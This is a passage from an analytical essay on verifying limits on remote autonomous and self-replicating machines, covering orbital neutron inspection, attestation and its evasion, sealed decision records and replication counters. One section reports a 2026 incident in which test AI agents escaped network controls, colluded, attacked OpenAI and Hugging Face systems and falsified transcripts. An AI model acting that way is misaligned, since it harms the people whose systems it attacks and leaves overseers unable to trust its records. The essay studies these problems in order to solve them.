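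A verifier could reduce this risk by waiting for two neutrons before raising an alarm. If the average is five, the chance of counting at least two is still 96%, while the chance of two false counts is below 0.1% even at the higher error rate. To restore a 99% chance of detection, the inspector would have to stay for just under ten days.

If a verifier used this test on thousands of satellites, most of its alarms would be false, as with any test for a rare violation. The test is much more useful on a satellite already under suspicion. On the supplement's figures, if the verifier initially put the chance of a weapon at 30%, detecting a single neutron would raise it to about 97%, and a whole inspection without one would lower it to 0.3%.

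These figures allow only for false counts from the atmosphere, but the protons would also knock some neutrons out of the ordinary metal in a harmless satellite. MIT says that normal satellites would emit far fewer neutrons than a weapon. This is true of light metals, kilogram for kilogram, but a satellite weighing several tonnes exposes much more surface to the protons than a weapon with an area of a tenth of a square metre. If a harmless satellite emitted even a fifth as many neutrons as a weapon, the inspector would have a 63% chance of counting at least one in the same period. The verifier would need to know how many neutrons to expect from a harmless satellite of similar size and design, perhaps by inspecting one first.

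Even a genuine excess of neutrons would not prove that the satellite carries a weapon. A space reactor also contains uranium, and the Outer Space Treaty does not ban reactors. Porteous suggests that states give notice of reactors and other nuclear power sources before launch, so that an inspector does not mistake them for bombs.

An operator could also try to hide the weapon by shielding it with polyethylene, a hydrogen-rich plastic that slows neutrons until the detector no longer registers them. The preprint leaves out shielding, but the Nature supplement estimates the effect of polyethylene.

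| Polyethylene around the weapon | Neutrons still detectable | Detector needed for a one-week inspection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.3 × 0.3 m |
| 5 cm | 30% | 0.6 × 0.5 m |
| 10 cm | 12% | 0.9 × 0.9 m |
| 20 cm | 3.4% | 1.6 × 1.7 m |

The original detector would need about seven months to find a weapon behind 20 cm of plastic. A larger detector would work faster but also collect more atmospheric neutrons. For the largest detector in the table, the same calculation would only guarantee that the chance of a false alarm was below about 28%, though a longer simulation might lower this upper bound.

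The supplement argues that shielding is harder in space than on the ground, because the plastic would trap the roughly 10 watts of heat from the weapon's radioactivity and might make the weapon less reliable over the years. This seems a fairly weak obstacle, since metal strips could probably conduct the heat out through the plastic, and a 20 cm layer around a cylinder 50 cm long and 20 cm wide would weigh only about 230 kg. Gamma rays emitted when neutrons hit the plastic might reveal the shielding, but Danagoulian leaves this to later research. Until someone does that work, detecting no neutrons for a week is good evidence only that there is no unshielded weapon.

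The calculation may overstate the difficulty of detection because it assumes 95 kg of uranium, while public information suggests that an American W87 warhead could contain 200 kg of fissionable material. The orbit matters more, because a weapon a few hundred kilometres up, or in geostationary orbit, would be hit by far fewer fast protons than one at 2,000 km. The inspector would then have to stay longer or move closer.

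Nobody has built the detector yet. Its electronics would have to survive the radiation that makes the method work and process hits at a very high rate. Danagoulian said in Physics World's *Satellite-based sensor system designed to detect nuclear weapons in space* that it is not yet known whether anyone can build a reliable one.

### How close is too close

Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, told Scientific American that the method could work in theory. He cautioned that 4 km is very close in space, and that following another country's satellite for a week could have political repercussions. At 10 metres per second, an inspector that was actually a weapon could cover that distance in under seven minutes.

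Danagoulian chose 4 km because satellites have come about this close before without causing a serious political crisis. The table compares some of these approaches with two distances that Acton and colleagues propose for keep-out zones. The times assume one detector and an unshielded weapon in Kosmos 2553's orbit.

| Distance | Origin of the figure | Time for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 km | Russia's Luch Olymp and the commercial satellite Intelsat 37E, 2022 | 7.4 days |
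| Under 10 km | American satellites and five Russian ones, 2016–2018 | Up to 46 days |
| About 12 km | The American USA 324 and the Chinese TJS-17, reported in 2025 | 66 days |
| 250 km | Proposed minimum when a satellite passes through a keep-out zone | 79 years |
| 700 km | Proposed radius of a keep-out zone | About 620 years |

Luch Olymp also came within 10 km of two other Intelsat satellites in 2015, and its successor came within 5 km of another in February 2025. But all these approaches were to a company's satellites in geostationary orbit, so they are weak evidence of how Russia would react if a foreign spacecraft stayed beside one of its military satellites at an altitude of 2,000 km for a week, with the declared purpose of proving a treaty violation. States have also objected to close approaches, as in February 2020, when the head of the US Space Force publicly complained that a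 Russian satellite was manoeuvring threateningly near an American government satellite.

The keep-out zones that Acton and colleagues propose would cover only satellites in geostationary orbit and in Molniya orbits, which are long ellipses often used to serve high northern latitudes, so they would not protect Kosmos 2553. A satellite changing position could enter another state's zone if its operator gave 24 hours' notice and it stayed at least 250 km from the protected satellite and left as soon as it could. An attacker that wanted to save fuel would need about a day to reach the centre of a zone. In *Nuclear Command-and-Control Satellites Should Be Off Limits*, Acton and MacDonald (2021) acknowledge that the zones could not stop an attack, but say they would give the target time to try to evade it.

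The same rule would make Danagoulian's method useless, because even the 250 km exception is more than 60 times the distance at which the method works. A treaty that combined keep-out zones with close inspection would therefore need a separate exception for inspectors. It might allow one inspector at a time, on a path announced in advance, with an agreed limit on closing speed. The owner of the inspected satellite could check these conditions with its own sensors.

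Dickey and Wilson (2023), in *Why There Should Not Be a Norm for “Minimum Safe Distance”*, argue against using spherical zones at all. Satellites in low orbit cross one another's paths at high speed, so one on the far side of the Earth may be a more immediate danger than one a few kilometres away in a matching orbit. In geostationary orbit, a 700 km zone would take up about ten of the slots that the International Telecommunication Union assigns to satellites and would extend into the graveyard region above. They prefer rules about threatening behaviour and better communication between operators.

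Their case is strong for low orbit. It is less convincing for geostationary orbit, because the Carnegie proposal would bind only satellites owned by the three states, and Acton and colleagues found that only seven would have needed to move in January 2021. A rule about behaviour would also accommodate inspection more easily than a fixed distance would. *Space Arms Control* suggests another approach, limiting how many of a country's satellites another country may approach closely at once. Such a limit could allow one spacecraft to inspect a suspect satellite while prohibiting a fleet of attackers from approaching many satellites together. But the proposal would also authorise pre-emptive self-defence as a last resort, so a state might shoot at inspectors if it thought there were too many.

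The main space powers may already observe some unwritten limits. According to openparliament.ca, a witness told Canada's parliamentary defence committee that there are probably tacit agreements about where satellites may go. The operator of an inspecting spacecraft could cross such a limit before learning that it exists.

### Why should anyone believe the inspector?

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026) summarises an unofficial meeting in Geneva on 26 and 27 May 2026, where officials and independent experts discussed how to verify the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Participants widely regarded renegotiating the treaty as unrealistic. Several thought inspection in orbit was difficult but increasingly feasible. The participants discussed neutron detectors, gamma-ray detectors and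 X-ray images, but expected no single method to be enough.

They distinguished inspections that the satellite's owner accepts from those it does not. To take an X-ray image, one spacecraft would send X-rays through the suspect satellite to another spacecraft on the far side, and all three would have to stay in line, which is hardly possible if the suspect moves away. More generally, they suggested that methods which need a longer stay at a greater distance are best suited to cooperative inspections. These would include Danagoulian's method, even though it needs no help from the suspect, because an unwilling operator with a working satellite could change its orbit before the week ended. A dead satellite could not do this, so Kosmos 2553 would now be easier to inspect than a working satellite.

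Several experts thought that a single inspecting spacecraft with a gamma-ray detector could examine a satellite without its owner's cooperation, but the summary gives no distance or observation time. Such inspections would always carry a risk of escalation, though some participants thought that the inspecting states could reduce that risk by announcing the mission publicly and carrying it out together.

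Some also doubted the value of a US-led inspection, because adversaries would call it rigged. They suggested sharing the technology, or at least the data, with neutral states that could reach their own conclusions. The problem has probably become worse since then, because the admission reported in Live Science's *US military confirms weapons in orbit* will make it harder for an American satellite to pass as a harmless inspector.

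Danagoulian is more optimistic about scientific evidence. "You can fake intelligence," he told MIT, "but you can't fake physics." He is right about the neutrons, but someone could still fake the recorded data. An inspection that found a weapon might produce only five counts in a week, and anyone with access to the data file could add five more lines. Even an honest verifier could struggle to persuade others, because a fault in the detector might produce the same few counts.

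States could deal with part of this problem before launch. Experts from the accused state, or from a neutral one both sides trust, could examine the detector and its software and watch it respond to a piece of uranium. In orbit, the inspector could first visit a satellite known to be harmless and another carrying a declared block of uranium, then go to the suspect. If it gave no signal at the harmless satellite and registered neutrons at the uranium, its result at the suspect would be much harder to dismiss. Two inspectors built by rival states would be more convincing still, but both would need permission to approach.

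The inspected state also has to trust the inspector. In the early 1960s American officials opposed inspection partly because it might expose their spy satellites, whose existence was secret, and Soviet diplomats were wary of it too. Porteous proposes agreed sensors that would reveal whether a warhead is present and nothing else about the satellite. A simple neutron count comes fairly close to this, but according to the preprint, the same detector might also be able to use the protons to image the satellite's interior. An operator with legitimate secrets would have good reason to demand that the inspector be unable to do so.

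### Inspectors for machines that are further away

Danagoulian's detector would be of little use under the sea. The protons that release the neutrons don't reach underwater vehicles, and water contains nearly as much hydrogen as polyethylene, so a few metres of it would stop almost all the neutrons anyway. An inspector checking an underwater vehicle for a warhead would have to find it, get almost within touching distance, and keep up with it throughout the check.

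The Moon is easier to reach but also lies outside the inner Van Allen belt. In any case, the main task at the lunar factory is to count machines and rounds of copying. A robot inspector could stay at the site permanently, so the operator would not get the advance notice that Article XII requires for a visit. It could follow the copying from the first round, even among machines hidden from satellites. But if it needed a day per machine, it would take 54 years to examine the 19,683 that exist after nine rounds. Even a random sample of 299 would take ten months, during which the factory might complete another round.

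An interstellar probe would be far harder to inspect, since the inspector would have to match its speed. If a probe left at 10% of the speed of light and an inspector followed a year later at 11%, the inspector would catch up 11 years after the probe's departure. It would then have to slow down by about 3,000 km per second to stay alongside; for comparison, Voyager 1 travels at only about 17 km per second. Launching the two together, or sending the inspector ahead to wait at the destination, would be much more practical. Either way, the parties would have to agree on the inspector before the probe left, because they could hardly add one later.

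At such distances the inspector would also be an autonomous machine that nobody could visit. It would have to decide how close to go, which machine to examine and whether an odd reading was a violation or a fault. Its owner might have given it hidden instructions, or it might break down and keep reporting that all was well. A second inspector sent to check the first would have the same problems.

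The problem is easier to manage if the inspector is much simpler than the machine it watches. An inspector does not need to copy itself or learn new behaviour, and its software could be short enough for both sides to examine before launch. The operator's machine could also measure the inspector's distance and report any approach that broke the agreed rules. This advantage would disappear if the inspected machine began to copy itself. A single inspector could not follow thousands of descendants, and an inspector that copied itself to keep up would need its own limit on copying, which someone would have to verify.

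The parties would also have to decide whether the inspector may act on what it finds. If it can only report, any response would still have to wait years for an order from Earth. If it can disable a machine that breaks the limit, it could respond within hours, but the operator would have to accept an armed spacecraft beside its probe for the whole mission, with software controlling when it fires.

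## Reports and proofs sent by the machine itself

A limit on what a machine may decide is hard to check even at close range, because the hardware can be the same whether a person or the machine makes the decision. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, describes this problem for armed drones, which about 40 countries own. The same drone could attack under remote control or choose its own targets, and only the control software would differ. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) write in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that the change could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

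Altmann thinks it is virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack on its own. Armed forces would be very unlikely to let foreign inspectors read their control software, and even if they did, they could load a different version after the inspectors left. A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easier to check, because bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible, but Altmann believes that so many countries already own such vehicles that they would not give them up.

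Outsiders can sometimes tell when a machine is acting without human control. Altmann mentions, as signs, reactions too fast for a person and swarms that split into more groups than their operators could plausibly steer. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests examining drones that have been shot down, since a drone that cannot receive commands almost certainly flew without them.

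Distance makes reaction speed a better test of whether a person made a decision. If a machine on the Moon responds to an unexpected event in under 2.6 seconds, it cannot have waited for a decision from Earth. On Mars the shortest possible wait is about six minutes. A faster reaction can prove a violation, but a slower one does not prove compliance, because a program can easily pause for as long as a person would have needed. Evidence that a person made the decision has to come from the machine and its operator.

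### Asking a machine what it is running

Spacecraft routinely send home telemetry, measurements of their own state such as temperature and battery charge. A verifier cannot rely on telemetry alone, because the operator's software produces it and could send any numbers it liked. Remote attestation is an attempt to get better evidence about that software. It usually has four steps:

1. The verifier sends a challenge, a random number that nobody has used before.
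2. The machine measures its software by computing a hash of it.
3. The machine combines the hash with the challenge, signs the result with a secret key and sends it back.
4. The verifier checks the signature, then compares the hash with the one that inspectors recorded before launch.

Because the challenge is new each time, the machine cannot reuse an old answer. A tampered program could still report the expected hash. Engineers have mainly guarded against this by using a protected chip or by timing the machine's reply.

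The usual chip is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which most modern personal computers contain in some form. It holds a secret key that software cannot read. When the computer starts, a small piece of fixed code measures the next program before running it, that program measures the one after, and so on. The chip stores the measurements in a register, R, which software cannot overwrite. Software can only add a new measurement m, and the chip then computes

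R_new = hash(R_old, m)

The final value depends on every program in the chain and on their order. A malicious program that starts late can add measurements but cannot remove the one taken before it started.

*TPM-Attest* (2026) tests this method as a way to stop cheating in online games. The case resembles a distant machine's because the player controls the computer and may have a reason to cheat. Over 50 runs, the first check averaged 15 seconds: 12.2 to read a log of about 8,000 entries, 2.1 to produce the signed answer, and 0.7 for the network and server. Later checks reused earlier work and took about three seconds.

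The chip method works at any distance, because a signature remains valid however late it arrives. For a machine on the Moon, the first check would take roughly 17 seconds. But the answer describes the machine as it was when the chip signed. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) examines this problem in road vehicles, with a system that normally renews its evidence every 2 seconds and tolerates gaps of up to 10. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 60 metres in 2 seconds and 300 metres in 10. Evidence from the nearest star would be more than four years old on arrival, and the machine could have completed several forbidden rounds of copying in that time.

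### Timing the answer

The other method needs no special chip. The verifier sends a challenge that starts a long calculation, in which the program repeatedly reads its own code. A tampered program can still produce the right answer, but it has to do extra work to hide the changes, so its answer arrives late.

In *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation*, Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues tested timing-based attestation on 31 identical office computers at the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation. Ten network links separated the computers from the verifier. Each check ran 2.5 million loops and took about 111 milliseconds, including network travel time.

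The researchers also wrote an attack that forged correct answers. In one part of the loop, it needed 14 instructions where the honest program needed five. The attack slowed the calculation by only 1.7% on average, or about 1.9 milliseconds, but the timing of honest answers varied much less than that. The standard deviation was at most 0.14 milliseconds for 30 of the 31 computers and 0.44 milliseconds for the other.

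They then set an alarm threshold from one computer's honest answers and applied it to the others. Honest computers sometimes crossed the threshold, but never more than twice in a row, whereas the attack crossed it repeatedly. A rule requiring three late answers in a row would have raised no false alarms in these data.

This is strong evidence for that particular attack, but Kovah and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove their self-check is as fast as possible. Someone might find a shorter forgery, or a gap in the calculation where extra instructions add no time.

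Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, try to close this gap with a calculation that has been proven to need a minimum amount of time and memory, at least in a mathematical model of a computer. The calculation covers all of the processor's fast memory, in random order, hundreds of times. Malicious code must occupy some of that memory to survive, but the correct answer also requires the original contents. The code must therefore keep moving data to and from slower memory, which adds a delay each time. Their prototype checked 192 kilobytes in 500 passes, which took about 10 seconds, and could detect a single added instruction.

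Their conditions would be hard to meet on a distant machine. The processor must run at a fixed speed, and overheating can change the result by tens of milliseconds. The verifier must physically possess the device. The attacker must also be unable to alter its hardware, but the operator of a lunar factory would probably have built that hardware.

### Why the stopwatch has to travel with the machine

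A signal's round trip to the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds. This varies between about 2.4 and 2.7 seconds over the month, but the verifier can calculate the travel time precisely and subtract it. Unpredictable delays are a bigger problem. To notice a forgery that adds 1.9 milliseconds, the verifier would need the delay at every ground station and relay satellite on the route to stay steady to about a millisecond. Resending one lost message would add another 2.6 seconds, nearly 1,400 times the delay the verifier was looking for.

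A longer calculation would lengthen the forger's delay. If the delay is 1.7% of the calculation time, it would reach 2.6 seconds in a calculation of about two and a half minutes. Kovah and colleagues considered much shorter interruptions unacceptable for office workers, and they expected a software-only check over long-distance networks to take too long to be practical. A factory, however, could perhaps stop work for a few minutes a day.

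But a longer calculation would not show which computer had done it. A second computer only 2% faster than the machine's own could do the calculation and cancel out the delay. The verifier can rule out a second computer by looking on a laboratory bench, but not on the Moon. If the challenge passes through the operator's ground station, the second computer could be on Earth. The operator could then keep the challenge there and also use the 2.6 seconds of travel time, giving it about 24 times as long as the honest calculation needs.

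A trusted device beside the machine would solve most of this. It would send the challenge along a short wire, time the answer and transmit a signed result to Earth. A computer on Earth could no longer help the machine cheat, because consulting it would add 2.6 seconds to a measurement accurate to microseconds. Doku and Dinda's prototype works this way, with a small microcontroller wired to the computer under test. Kovah and colleagues built a version in which the computer's own TPM does the timing. They recognised that this was somewhat contradictory, because the stopwatch method was meant for computers without a TPM. At lunar distance, both methods therefore depend on a trusted part and its key.

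A signed answer may also come from a genuine chip in the wrong machine. *Catching the Cuckoo* describes an attack in which an impostor passes the challenge to an honest computer elsewhere and returns that computer's signed answer. The paper proposes using a smart card to measure how long the chip takes to answer, since relaying the challenge adds time. Without a similar check at the lunar factory, one compliant machine could answer for many that violate the limits.

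### Sealed records of each decision

Attestation verifies a machine's software, but it does not show who made a particular choice, which is what a limit on decisions governs. Gubrud and Altmann propose recording each choice made with remotely controlled weapons and checking the record later. Altmann's 2024 article describes the scheme in more detail.

When an operator orders an attack, the control station stores what the operator saw, the commands given, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The weapon records when it fired. The state keeps these records secret in "black boxes". Devices called "glass boxes" compute a hash of each record and store the hash with the time. The designers chose that name because the devices' hardware and software are public. The control station also sends its hash to the weapon's glass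 box immediately after the attack, which shows that the two were in contact.

A treaty organisation collects the hashes of attack records during inspections or over a secure link. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, it can ask for the original record of an attack, chosen at random or because something looked suspicious. It hashes the record and compares the result with the hash it already holds, which would expose any change made since that hash was collected. The hashes reveal nothing about the attacks, so leaking them would do no harm.

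Sending a hash of the record suits distant machines quite well because the hash is so short. Voyager 1 usually sends data at 160 bits per second, and at that rate a 256-bit hash would take 1.6 seconds. The full record could stay on the machine until someone asked for it, although it would be lost if the machine failed first.

Distance also allows a stricter check on the times. The original scheme only requires the order to come before the shot. If a person on Earth approves a round of copying on the Moon, the approval has to come at least 1.3 seconds before the copying starts, because the signal takes that long to arrive. An approval stamped any later could not have caused the copying. The pictures the person relied on must be at least 2.6 seconds older than the action, and on Mars they could be 44 minutes older, so the records would also show how out of date the person's information was.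 These checks require clocks that the operator cannot secretly adjust.

The scheme is less effective at showing that a person actually made a decision. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. Someone who approved everything the software suggested would still leave perfect records. In the lunar factory's thirteenth round, 531,441 machines would each be ready to make two copies. If a person spent 10 seconds approving each machine's request, the work would take about 185 eight-hour days. A single approval for the whole round would cover more than a million new machines.

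Gubrud and Altmann also want the commander to have enough information to judge an attack without relying on the machine's assessment. On a battlefield, this information might come from other sensors or from people nearby. The operator of a distant machine may have only what the machine sends, so tampered software could send false pictures that lead the operator to give approval in good faith.

An action might also leave no record. The weapon's glass box is supposed to detect each shot independently, but an operator might bypass it or use an unregistered weapon. Gubrud and Altmann rely on regular inspections to check that the boxes are present and working, but such inspections are impossible for a probe near another star. Altmann writes that the possibilities for cheating still need systematic study.

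### Is a limit on autonomy "technically unverifiable"?

Mittelsteadt is more hopeful about checking the machine itself. Besides verification zones that inspectors would open, he proposes several devices and inspections that could show whether it still complies.

| Proposal | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Every order to a critical part passes through a short program that inspectors can read | Existing machines may be hard to divide up, and the bottleneck may slow them |
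| Chip inspection | Inspectors look for specialised AI chips in the critical part | Ordinary processors can also run AI, though often more slowly |
| Hashing device | A fitted device hashes the software from time to time and broadcasts the result | It is intrusive, and so far only an idea |
| Emission sensor | A sensor learns the radio emissions of the approved software and reports unfamiliar ones | Emissions change as circuits age and surroundings vary |

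The checkpoint looks the most useful for a distant machine, because designers could build it in from the start and keep it short enough to prove correct. Chip inspection is less promising. Kallenborn considers the absence of an AI chip strong evidence that a drone cannot act autonomously, but Mittelsteadt warns that small drones may be able to do so without one. This warning applies even more to a lunar factory, which could spend an hour on a decision that a drone must make in a fraction of a second.

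Mittelsteadt is too confident about the emission sensor. He cites research that detected malicious software by its emissions more than 99% of the time, and concludes that a similar sensor could detect violations beyond reasonable doubt. But he does not give a false-alarm rate, which matters more when violations are rare. Radiation and extreme temperatures in space would also age the circuits, which could keep causing false alarms.

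The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the American government, calls arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* (2021). It argues that states have no feasible way to show one another whether a weapon is autonomous. Foreign inspectors would need access to the weapon's code at short notice, and states would refuse because inspection could expose weaknesses in their systems.

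Altmann agrees that nobody can rule out autonomy in advance, and the commission recommends research on weapons that produce "authenticatable records of operation", which inspectors could spot-check after a suspected violation. Gubrud and Altmann had proposed something similar eight years earlier. The remaining dispute is whether inspectors need to read all the code. Mittelsteadt's verification zones are meant to make that unnecessary.

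The commission had the better case about the weapons of 2021, since nobody had built them with checkpoints and Mittelsteadt's devices were only concepts. Its argument is weaker for a civilian machine not yet built, because the operator would have fewer secrets to protect and a licence could require a checkpoint before the design was finished. The commission also had non-technical reasons for opposing a ban, including its expectation that Russia or China would not keep their promises.

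The commission also thinks that an autonomous weapon may need human approval less often in a predictable place with few people, such as underwater or in space, than in a city. This makes sense if the aim is to limit harm to bystanders, but it would give a verifier fewer recorded decisions, each covering more of the machine's behaviour, in the places where other evidence is hardest to get.

### What a valid answer leaves open

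If the chip is genuine, the signature is valid and the hash matches, the verifier knows which program the machine had loaded when the chip measured it. Like a hash taken before launch, this does not show that the program will behave correctly.

The measurement may also miss changes outside the code it covers. *rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026) tests hash checks on programs that help run mobile phone networks. The checks took only milliseconds and detected changes to the code they measured, but missed changes elsewhere. In the lunar factory, a check of the control program might miss a change to the setting for how many rounds the licence allows.

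A program that can predict the next check can restore the approved software just beforehand and replace it again afterwards. Kovah and colleagues stress that chip-based and timing-based checks can both fail in this way. Checking at unpredictable times makes the swap more likely to be detected. At long distances, the trusted device beside the machine would have to choose those times, because a challenge from Earth could arrive only as often as the link allowed.

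Some schemes record what a program does as it runs. *ScaRR* (2018), for example, reports the paths a program takes through its code. In one experiment, a million measurements came to about 80 megabytes, which compression reduced by more than 95% on average. Over a link as slow as Voyager 1's, the uncompressed data would take about 46 days to send, and the compressed data about two. A distant machine could hardly send a full account of its behaviour this way, but it might manage one for the few hundred lines of code that control copying.

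The verifier must also trust whoever made the chip. The manufacturer could keep a copy of the secret key, or someone could steal it, and anyone who has the key can sign false answers that look genuine. Doku and Dinda argue that once an attacker has the secrets, no cryptographic method can establish whether the device is still compromised. People could replace a suspect computer on Earth, but a machine near another star would have to keep the one it has.

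Withdrawing a stolen key is also slow in space. *Toward Space-Based Public Key Systems* (2026) warns that if notice of a withdrawal arrives late, systems may keep trusting a compromised certificate, the digital document that links a key to its owner. A verifier on Earth could stop accepting the key at once, but a probe at the nearest star would keep obeying orders signed with it until Earth's warning arrived 4.24 years later.

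### What silence means

An operator that cannot forge an answer may instead send nothing. Doku and Dinda say that their method does not defend against somebody who cuts the power or jams the link. The Linux Plumbers Conference's *A Ridiculously Short Intro into Device Attestation* adds that somebody has to act when fresh evidence does not arrive. An administrator can disconnect a computer that stops reporting from an office network until someone has examined it, but nobody can do that to a distant probe.

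Spacecraft often fail to send usable reports for reasons unrelated to any breach of limits. Chandrayaan-1 had been silent for about seven years when engineers found it. Voyager 1 sent unreadable data for about five months from November 2023 because of a faulty memory chip. Spacecraft at Mars lose reliable contact for about two weeks every 26 months, when the Sun comes between Mars and Earth. Because this gap is predictable, an operator could plan a breach to fall within it.

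Suppose that 10,000 probes are subject to a limit, 1% of them violate it, and every violator permanently switches off its transmitter. Suppose also that 3% of the compliant probes suffer a permanent transmitter fault. The silent probes would then be 100 violators and 297 compliant probes, so a silent probe would have about a 25% chance of being a violator. That is far above the original 1%, but still a poor basis for an accusation. Waiting longer would not help, because both groups would stay silent.

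Other evidence might show whether a silent machine has failed or is withholding reports. A telescope could show whether a satellite is still manoeuvring or is tumbling, as one did for Kosmos 2553. A satellite that keeps changing its orbit but sends no reports is much more suspicious than one that drifts.

A machine that is out of contact can store dated evidence and hand it over later, because a TPM can sign readings of its own clock. An underwater vehicle that numbered and signed one record an hour would return from three weeks at sea with 504 records. If number 300 were missing, the verifier could ask why. The records would not show what the vehicle did between them, and they would not help if it never came back.

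The parties can also agree in advance how to treat missing reports. Counting them as violations gives operators a strong reason to fit spare transmitters, but some will be penalized for accidents. If missing reports have no consequences, any operator can hide a violation by switching off a radio. The first rule seems better for machines that can copy themselves, because a mistaken penalty does less harm than an unnoticed line of copies.

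### The agents that left their test in July 2026

A recent case on Earth involving AI agents shows how much a verifier can learn from records when the operator cooperates. AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models that the company was testing for cybersecurity skills in July got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

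OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. Two worked for METR, which tests advanced AI models, and one for Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they found in six days at the company. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

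The researchers could reconstruct most of what happened between 8 and 13 July from these records. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The researchers concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. The transcripts also showed agents recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joining in anyway. A telescope or inspector satellite could not have provided such evidence about the agents' decisions, although an agent's written reasoning may not fully explain why it acted.

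Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, though only on a small scale, and a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data. If OpenAI had deposited hashes of the records with an outside body as the agents worked, it would have been possible to detect later changes, but not entries that were false from the start. The researchers also had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

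The inquiry also depended on OpenAI, which chose what to share and could remove confidential details. The researchers say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They did not check OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators would need to be able to do for a thorough inquiry: run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. For a distant machine, this would mean keeping an exact working copy on Earth.

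Detection was slow, even though the agents ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. The company's technical report, covered in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents had probably been responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began and 12 days after the agents had started to communicate. The first public warning came from the victim. If a lunar factory ran a forbidden fourteenth round, there might be no victim to report it.

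## Machines that copy themselves

Inspectors could examine the first lunar factory before it left Earth, and a trusted device beside it could keep checking its software. But other machines would build the 1,594,322 copies that might follow, and nobody would examine those. Each copy would have to inherit the limit intact and pass it on, so a fault in one could spread to all the copies descended from it.

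Copying also weakens some checks that work for a single machine. A copy made from lunar rock has no protected chip to hold a key for remote attestation, unless the factory brought a supply of chips from Earth. If the parent gives the copy a key instead, the verifier has to trust the parent. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to build the limit into the copying process.

### What counts as a copy

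*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) cites a NASA study's point that self-replication would be very simple if a robot only had to insert a fuse into another robot to duplicate itself. An operator could get around a limit in the same way, by stockpiling machines that lack only a fuse and then finishing them all in a day. The limit should therefore cover machines that are nearly complete.

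*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) defines an "autonomous replicator" as a device that contains both the equipment and the instructions to build another like itself. This definition excludes a machine that has the equipment but receives its instructions by radio. The exclusion is reasonable for ranking dangers, but a limit on the number of autonomous replicators would not cover such machines, which can multiply just as fast while they receive instructions.

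### A strip that gets shorter

Ellery proposes a mechanical version of telomeres for self-replicating machines. Telomeres are stretches of repeated DNA at the ends of human chromosomes, and they lose between 50 and 200 letters each time a cell divides. When they become too short, usually after about 50 divisions, the cell stops dividing.

The machine would keep its blueprint in magnetic core memory, an old technology in which each bit is the direction of magnetisation of a small ring. Core memory is bulky, at about one cubic metre per million bits, but it withstands radiation well and Ellery thinks the machine could make it from lunar materials. A strip of blank memory cells is attached to the blueprint, with one cell for each permitted round of copying. Each round has four steps:

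1. The parent removes one cell from its own strip.
2. A second counter sets how many copies the parent will build in this round, normally two.
3. The parent builds the body of a copy, with a blank memory and a strip as short as its own now is.
4. The parent copies the blueprint into the blank memory.

Unlike a biological cell, which no longer exists after it divides, a machine survives copying itself. The original machine's strip must therefore shrink along with those of its copies, or it could keep starting new lines of copies forever. Ellery prefers to physically remove a cell from the strip, which he considers more robust than reducing a number in the software.

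The lunar factory would start with 13 cells and remove one before the first round, so it and its two copies would each have 12. After the second round there would be nine machines with 11 cells each, and after the thirteenth there would be 1,594,323 machines with none. By then the original factory would have built 26 copies itself.

A verifier could learn much more from the strips than from a count of the machines. A machine with k cells left can lead to at most 3^k machines, including itself. When it copies itself, it becomes three machines with k − 1 cells each, and their combined maximum is still 3 × 3^(k−1) = 3^k. If the verifier adds up 3^k for every machine, the total can fall when machines break down, but it can never rise above the original 3^13, or 1,594,323, unless the limit is broken. Suppose inspectors find 28 machines with ten cells each. The total is then at least 28 × 59,049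 = 1,653,372, which is too high. If the operator landed only one machine, these 28 would prove a violation while the population was still tiny.

But this proof works only if the strips are genuine. A machine that can build a strip of 12 cells for its copy can presumably build one of 13, so an operator who wanted more rounds might have to change only one instruction. Some human cells do something similar with telomerase, an enzyme that lengthens telomeres. It is active in 85–90% of human tumours, according to Ellery.

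The parties could instead use cells that the machine cannot make, such as numbered chips from Earth. If each copy needed one chip weighing a gram, the whole project would need about 1.6 tonnes of them. Inspectors could count the chips before launch, and each chip could hold a secret key for attestation.

### When a counter fails

The damage depends on whether the copies inherit the fault. Suppose the mechanism that removes cells jams in the original factory when 12 cells are left, but works normally in its copies. The factory then keeps building copies with 12 cells each, and each copy can lead to 531,441 machines. Each round the factory completes eventually adds 1,062,882 machines. If the mechanism jams when one cell is left, each round adds six.

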